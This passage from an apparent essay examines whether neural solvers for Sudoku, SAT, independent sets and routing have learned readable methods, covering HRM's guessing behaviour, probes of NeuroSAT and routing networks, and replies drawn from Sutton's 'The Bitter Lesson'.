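The strongest solvers, including ReduMIS, often disagreed with the greedy rule in the first third of the sequence and mostly agreed with it after that. LwD, the best of the trained networks, did the same, so it had learned something more than the greedy rule. DIFUSCO rarely agreed with the greedy rule at any stage. This helps explain why local search improved DIFUSCO's sets so much but added less than one node to LwD's average on the same graphs.

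LTFT supports the critics' case, since its training mostly reproduced a rule that fits in one sentence. But people learned from the analysis that greedy choices in this problem are harmful early on and nearly harmless later. Wu and colleagues suggest using a network for the early choices and a greedy algorithm for the rest. They could have found the pattern without networks, though, because it is just as clear in ReduMIS's solutions.

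### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model fills in a grid

Although HRM solves more than half of the hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, it can fail on a grid with one empty square. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, took completed grids and blanked out a row or a single square. HRM reached and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution in an early round and then changed it, and sometimes it never got the missing digit right.

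HRM failed on easy puzzles because it had seen only very hard puzzles and their solutions, so it had little training in how to finish an almost complete grid or leave a finished one alone. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised the score on hard ones to 59.9%.

They also followed HRM's progress on individual puzzles and found that on a hard one, the error typically stays level for many rounds and then drops to zero almost at once. Averaging over many puzzles hides this, because the average error falls smoothly from round to round, which looks like steady reasoning. In other cases HRM settles on a wrong grid and stays there. Ren and Liu mapped the surroundings of one such grid and found that it broke fewer rules than the grids near it, so HRM would have had to pass through worse grids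 to reach the solution. Min-conflicts can get stuck in the same way, although Ren and Liu caution that they have not shown that HRM minimises the number of broken rules.

They concluded that HRM is guessing, and that more guesses should therefore help. They ran it on nine extra copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. In each case, they took a vote among the runs that had settled on an answer:

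| Method | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| HRM | 55.0% |
| With ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| With relabelled copies | 73.2% |
| With both | 85.4% |
| With both, and easier puzzles in training | 96.9% |

The improvement is good evidence for their diagnosis. Norvig's program also guesses, so guessing isn't a flaw in itself. But his program can prove that a guess was wrong and then never tries it again, while HRM can stay on a wrong answer until it runs out of rounds.

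*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested how much useful information remains when such a network fails. A version of TRM, HRM's smaller successor, failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles. A backtracking search limited to the network's four highest-scoring digits for each square solved 223 of these. With only two or three digits per square, the search hardly helped. The network had therefore narrowed down the possibilities on many puzzles it got wrong. This doesn't help solve Sudoku, because an ordinary backtracking search can try all nine digits and doesn't need the network.

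In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) describe HRM as refining its answer step by step under the rules, which seems to contradict the idea that it guesses. They erased or replaced parts of its internal state during a run. Erasing the "high" state did more damage in later rounds than earlier ones, and moving a later "high" state into an earlier round slightly improved the result. This supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that "high" is simply the current answer. But these results are averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu's averages also improved smoothly. The two accounts are compatible, because if each puzzle improves suddenly but in a different round, the average will still look gradual.

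Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. By the last round, their probes were about 90% accurate at detecting, for example, whether a row broke the rules. But removing the directions in the state that the probes relied on hurt HRM's performance no more than removing random directions. So a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, or that it also stores elsewhere. Rodrigues and Kang also looked for a small set of features that controls HRM's answers, but didn't find one.

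Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the state of one square and measured where the effects appeared. In HRM's "high" state, 37% of the change stayed in the same 3×3 box, which contains 11% of the squares. Over repeated rounds, these local changes built up into a solution for the whole grid. Constraint propagation would produce this pattern, but so would many other methods. After three inspections, nobody can yet write down HRM's method as steps a person could follow.

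### Methods that people have read out of networks

Researchers have had more success with other networks. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the written steps of a solver like Norvig's, including its wrong guesses. It completed 97.5% of new grids. Their probes could detect with perfect accuracy whether a given row, column or box already contained a given digit. The researchers had expected the network to record which digit was in each square, but the probes could read this with only 80% accuracy.

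The network does use this information. When Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the network's internal state as if the digit it was about to place were already in the square's row, column and box, it chose a different move in 99% of cases. They also found parts of the middle layers that read particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of the digits already there. In the last layer, individual neurons respond when a particular square has only one possible digit left and raise that digit's score.

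This is constraint propagation, and a person could follow it from the description. But the network's training examples came from a solver that uses the same rule, so Kniazev and Fijalkow recovered a method that people had already built into the training data. Their account explains how the network fills in forced digits, but not how it chooses its guesses or why it fails on 2.5% of grids.

NeuroSAT is a better test because its training examples contained no solving steps, only labels saying whether each formula was satisfiable. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, found that much of its behaviour depends on a quantity called support. A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true, so its support is the number of clauses that would become false if its value changed. Here is an example in which a, b, c and d are all true:

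```
(1)  not-a or not-b or not-c     false
(2)  a or not-b or not-d         true only because of a
(3)  b or not-c or not-d         true only because of b
(4)  not-a or c or d             true because of c and d
```

Changing a, b or c would fix clause 1. Changing a breaks clause 2 and changing b breaks clause 3, but c has no support, so changing it solves the formula.

NeuroSAT stores 128 numbers for each variable and another 128 for its negation. Shoham and colleagues found that two combinations of these numbers account for about 98% of the variation. The sign of the main combination gives the variable's current value, and its size indicates the variable's support. They summarised the network's behaviour as an ordinary algorithm:

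```
give each variable the value that makes most of its entries true
work out the support of every variable
repeat: pick a variable at random, favouring low support, and change its value
```

This is a form of WalkSAT, a classical local search. Shoham and colleagues used NeuroSAT's tendencies to improve WalkSAT. Their version changes an unsupported variable in a false clause two thirds of the time, and one with a support of 1 the rest of the time. On formulas with 1,500 variables, it found solutions about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT.

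Their work also offers some evidence about NeuroSAT's failures. In successful runs on dense formulas, the main combination was in the expected range for 76% of variables with a support of 1. This share was 60% in failed runs that ended close to a solution and 43% in those that ended far from one.

This episode resembles the discovery of min-conflicts inside the Hubble network, but people learned less from it. SAT researchers already knew about support, and FMS, the local search that beat the networks in Skenderi and colleagues' tests, uses almost the same count. Shoham and colleagues looked for ideas they knew, so they could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also say their algorithm isn't an exact copy of NeuroSAT, and can't explain how NeuroSAT chooses its changes in the first 30 rounds, when it makes most of them.

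To show that the ideas were teachable, they trained a much simpler network to imitate NeuroSAT's internal states. They describe its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but their appendix shows that it solved 16% of the hardest random formulas, compared with 43% for NeuroSAT, so it evidently didn't learn all of NeuroSAT's method.

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Beyond Solving*, inspected routing networks for practical purposes and did not look for a readable method. Suppose a driver has 100 stops, must skip one and wants to shorten the route as much as possible. The planner could remove each stop in turn and solve the problem again 100 times. Narad and colleagues instead trained a probe to pick out the best candidates from the internal state of a routing network, so that the planner would have to check only five. They also trained probes to find the link between two stops that would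 be most costly to lose. The table shows how often the best choice was among the top five:

| Task | Simple repair rule | Probe on map data | Probe on network's state | Probe on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip a stop, 100 stops | 65.5% | 30.9% | 69.8% | 69.6% |
| Skip a stop, 500 stops | 19.5% | 34.1% | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| Lose a link, 100 stops | 20.7% | 27.9% | 25.8% | 29.7% |
| Lose a link, 500 stops | 20.9% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 46.0% |

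When a stop is skipped, the repair rule joins the stops on either side and measures the saving. With 100 stops, it was better than the probes at identifying the single best stop to skip. The network's state clearly contains useful information about how a route would change, but nobody gained a better understanding of how to plan one. Training the probes also required routes recalculated by LKH, the classical solver.

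These inspections show that a trained network need not remain a black box. But they also support the complaint that a working network lets people put off understanding, because each explanation took a separate project. NeuroSAT dates from 2019, and Shoham and colleagues explained it five years later.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that insisting on understanding has often held AI back. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess and Go, where researchers had spent years trying to build expert knowledge into their programs.

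Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends two general methods, learning and search, and most of the classical solvers in this dispute are forms of search. Backtracking on a Sudoku grid uses the rules of the puzzle and no expert strategies, and it runs faster on faster computers, so the essay gives no reason to replace it with a neural network. Its argument is stronger against programs such as the traveling salesman solver LKH, which contain decades of human ingenuity about which links to exchange. Even there, the most successful alternative so far may be language models that write better code, as SATLUTION's did for SAT, and people can read that code. The essay's argument is also about the long run, but existing programs for 2-SAT and 9×9 Sudoku are already exact and take almost no time, so more computing power can improve little.

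Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost point out that solvers constantly make decisions for which there is no adequate theory, such as which variable to branch on, and that programmers settle these by intuition and experiment. A network that takes over such a decision displaces little understanding, because there was little to begin with. Branch and bound also keeps its guarantee of optimality when a network chooses the branching variable.

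This reply can apply even when a good algorithm is known, as long as the algorithm leaves important choices open, as branch and bound and the search in a modern SAT solver do. It doesn't apply to the 2-SAT method, which follows implications and has no choice that affects the answer or makes much difference to the running time. The reply also doesn't justify replacing a whole solver, since that discards the parts people understand along with the parts they don't.

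Defenders can also say that critics hold networks to a standard of understanding that classical solvers don't meet. SAT is NP-hard, yet CDCL solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of why those formulas are so much easier than the worst case. SATzilla had to learn each solver's running time from data because theory couldn't predict it.

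In another example, Wu and colleagues compared the independent sets found by ReduMIS with a conjectured limit for fast algorithms on large random graphs. For 10,000 nodes with 100 links each, the limit is about 461 nodes. ReduMIS found a set of 671, and even the greedy algorithm found one of 614. The conjecture could still be true, because it concerns graphs that grow indefinitely, and a related proof assumes more than 480 million links per node. But it does almost nothing to explain why ReduMIS does well on graphs that people use.

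This is a good reply to the claim that people fully understand classical solvers. People only partly understand why CDCL is fast, but they can use another program to check that its answers are correct. A network that only outputs "unsatisfiable" provides no explanation of its speed and no reason to believe its answer.

The reply works better when the classical method is also a heuristic. LKH can't prove that its tours are optimal, and nobody can say in advance how close to optimal they will be on a new map. A routing network has the same two weaknesses. The critic can still say that a programmer can read LKH's code, follow each exchange and change the program when the problem changes. But this advantage is a matter of degree, and if a network found better tours in the same time, that could reasonably outweigh it.
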